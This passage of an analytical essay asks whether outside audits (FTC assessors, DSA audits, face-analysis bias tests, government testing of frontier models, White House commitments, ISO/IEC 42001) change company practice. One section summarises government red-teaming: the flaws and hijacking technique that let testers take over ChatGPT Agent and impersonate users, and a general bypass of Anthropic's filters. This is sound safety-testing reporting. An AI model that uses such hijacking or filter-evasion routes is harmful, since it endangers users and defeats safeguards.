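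According to the FTC, the new assessor under these terms found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. FTC staff said their number and seriousness posed "substantial risks to the public", as quoted in Wilson Sonsini's *Round Three FTC Proposes Further Restrictions on Meta’s Privacy Practices* (2023). In May 2023, the FTC proposed to bar Meta, as the company was by then called, from making money from the data of children and teenagers, and from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme complied with the order.

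The assessor's better terms probably helped produce a more honest assessment, but the 2020 order that put the settlement into effect also demanded more of Facebook, so an equally strict assessor would have had more to criticise. Most of the details are redacted in the public version of the FTC's document, so outsiders cannot tell how bad the gaps were or which of them Meta closed. The FTC's charges were also preliminary, and Meta had the right to respond. The episode is better evidence that an assessor's terms affect what the assessor reports than that assessments improve privacy.

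### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's conclusion on each legal duty can be positive, positive with comments or negative. If the auditor recommends changes, the platform has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will make each change or why it won't. The platform publishes this report and the audit report, with some parts removed. The first set came out in late 2024.

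These audit rules are much stronger on paper than ISO/IEC 42001 certification, since the platform cannot leave a duty out of the audit or withhold a negative conclusion, and the European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. However, the platform still chooses and pays the auditor. In its implementation reports, the platform gives its own account of what it changed after a negative conclusion, and outsiders have to wait for the next audit to see whether it made those changes.

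The effects of the audits are also hard to separate from those of the Commission's own investigations. In December 2025, the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million over its paid check marks, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to its data. The Commission had opened that case in December 2023, almost a year before the first audits appeared. X's auditor therefore deserves little credit for any changes X makes in response to the fine.

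### Companies named in a public test

In the best-known case of companies improving after an outside examination, two researchers worked without an audit contract. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a test of commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They ran 1,270 photographs of members of parliament through products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. All three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

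Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in 2019 in *Actionable Auditing*. They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not named. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First test | Repeat test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
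| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months of the first test. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests, though not conclusively, that being named made a difference, because otherwise the whole industry should have improved. The first test did not include Amazon or Kairos, so they might have improved too, from an even worse start. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the test used and could have concentrated on those.

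This fault was unusually easy to fix because a company could measure it with one number, retrain the software, and gain both better publicity and a better product. A weak process for approving releases can't be measured so simply, and strengthening it may slow the company down.

### Faults that government testers found

Government testers have since found faults in frontier AI systems that the developers then fixed. In September 2025, OpenAI described two previously unknown security flaws that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The center showed that by combining the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, an attacker could control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business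 day.

The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to changes in the product. OpenAI had given the testers information and model versions that were not public. Anthropic also let both institutes test its safeguards. After they found a general way around its filters, Anthropic redesigned part of the system instead of just blocking that method.

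These are the clearest examples of outsiders making a frontier model safer, but they differed considerably from management-system audits. The testers attacked the product and could show the developer a working exploit, which is hard to dispute. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would instead ask why the company's own tests had missed the flaws and whether it had changed those tests. Both jobs are useful, since finding two flaws does not necessarily improve the company's ability to find a third.

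The developers reported these successes themselves and had an incentive to choose flattering ones. If a tester found a fault and the developer chose not to fix it, the public might never hear of it. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often testers' findings lead to fixes.

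### Promises that nobody audited

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Apple joined in 2024. The White House arranged no audits and set no penalties. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence.

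The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple came last at 13%. Companies scored lowest on the commitment to secure model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores they describe for individual companies.

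Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, so a score of 53% does not mean that companies kept about half their promises. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company that protected its model weights well without disclosing it could score zero for that commitment. Scores could also be too high. Fourteen companies received full credit for marking AI-generated images and sound, many of them because their models produced neither. Some promises were so vague that the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did things that worked against the promise.

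Every company described what its model could do, which helps to sell the model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared information with the government, through agreements that let a public institute test their models. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats. Companies seem to have disclosed most where it also served their business, although they also have good reasons to say little about security.

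The scoring also has no baseline. Some companies were testing their models for dangerous abilities before they committed to doing so, so Wang and colleagues could not tell which practices the commitments had changed. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, stating what they did for each one and what they would not have done otherwise.

Compliance with the later Frontier AI Safety Commitments was easier to check because they required each signatory to publish a safety framework. Twelve of the twenty signatories had done so by December 2025.

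### What seems to make the difference

The table compares these cases with ISO/IEC 42001 certification on features that might explain why some outside examinations had more effect than others.

| | Could the company keep a bad result private? | Legal force | Who chose the questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face-analysis test | No | None | The researchers |
| Government tests of frontier models | Often | None | The testers, within agreed limits |
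| Local Law 144 | In practice, yes | Fines, with weak enforcement | The city |
| Facebook under the 2012 order | Mostly | An FTC order | Facebook and the FTC |
| Digital Services Act | No, apart from redactions | Fines of up to 6% of turnover | The EU |
| White House commitments of 2023 | No examination took place | None | The White House and the companies |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | None | ISO and IEC, and partly the company |

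Legal force alone did little to change practice. Most employers in New York published nothing even though they faced fines, while IBM, Microsoft and Megvii improved their results within months without facing fines for them. Fines work only if regulators are likely to impose them, and the Comptroller's review shows that this was unlikely in New York. The Facebook case supports the same reading, because the 2012 order was legally binding from the start, but the assessor's reports became critical only after a scandal led the FTC to return to the case.

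Publicity appears to work when the examined company cannot control it. Local Law 144 was also meant to work through publicity, but an employer could decide that the law did not apply, withhold a bad report or replace an old one. The public therefore saw a flattering selection. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central repository where auditors file every report directly, which would remove most of these choices.

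Access matters more for some faults than for others. Buolamwini and Gebru needed only the service any customer could buy, because the fault showed in the product. Weak safeguards against biological misuse are harder to study from outside, and the British testers could do more because OpenAI gave them special access. But access helps little if the auditor uses it to confirm what the company chose to show. PwC could examine Facebook's controls from inside and still gave the company favourable verdicts.

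The auditor's freedom to choose the questions may be the most neglected of the four. The researchers who tested face-analysis software succeeded largely because they examined results for darker-skinned women, which the companies' overall accuracy figures had hidden. PwC, by contrast, worked mainly from 61 controls that described how Facebook's programme was supposed to run. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be free to define their own measures and criteria and adjust the scope as problems emerge, instead of just confirming the approach a company has already selected.

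If auditors have too much freedom, companies cannot prepare for their questions, and customers cannot compare the results of auditors with different interests. ISO/IEC 42001 has fixed clauses partly for this reason. One solution is to keep the fixed criteria and reserve some of the audit days, perhaps a fifth, for whatever the auditor thinks most worrying. At 16 auditor days, that would be about three days, enough to follow one dangerous model from training to release.

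The cases are too few and too different to rank these features with any confidence. The faults in the successful cases were the easiest to see and fix, which might explain the improvement better than anything about the examiners. Still, a company that wants its next ISO/IEC 42001 audit to affect more than its paperwork can change two of the four features by contract. It can let the auditor choose some of the questions, and it can agree in advance to publish the auditor's summary, whatever the result.
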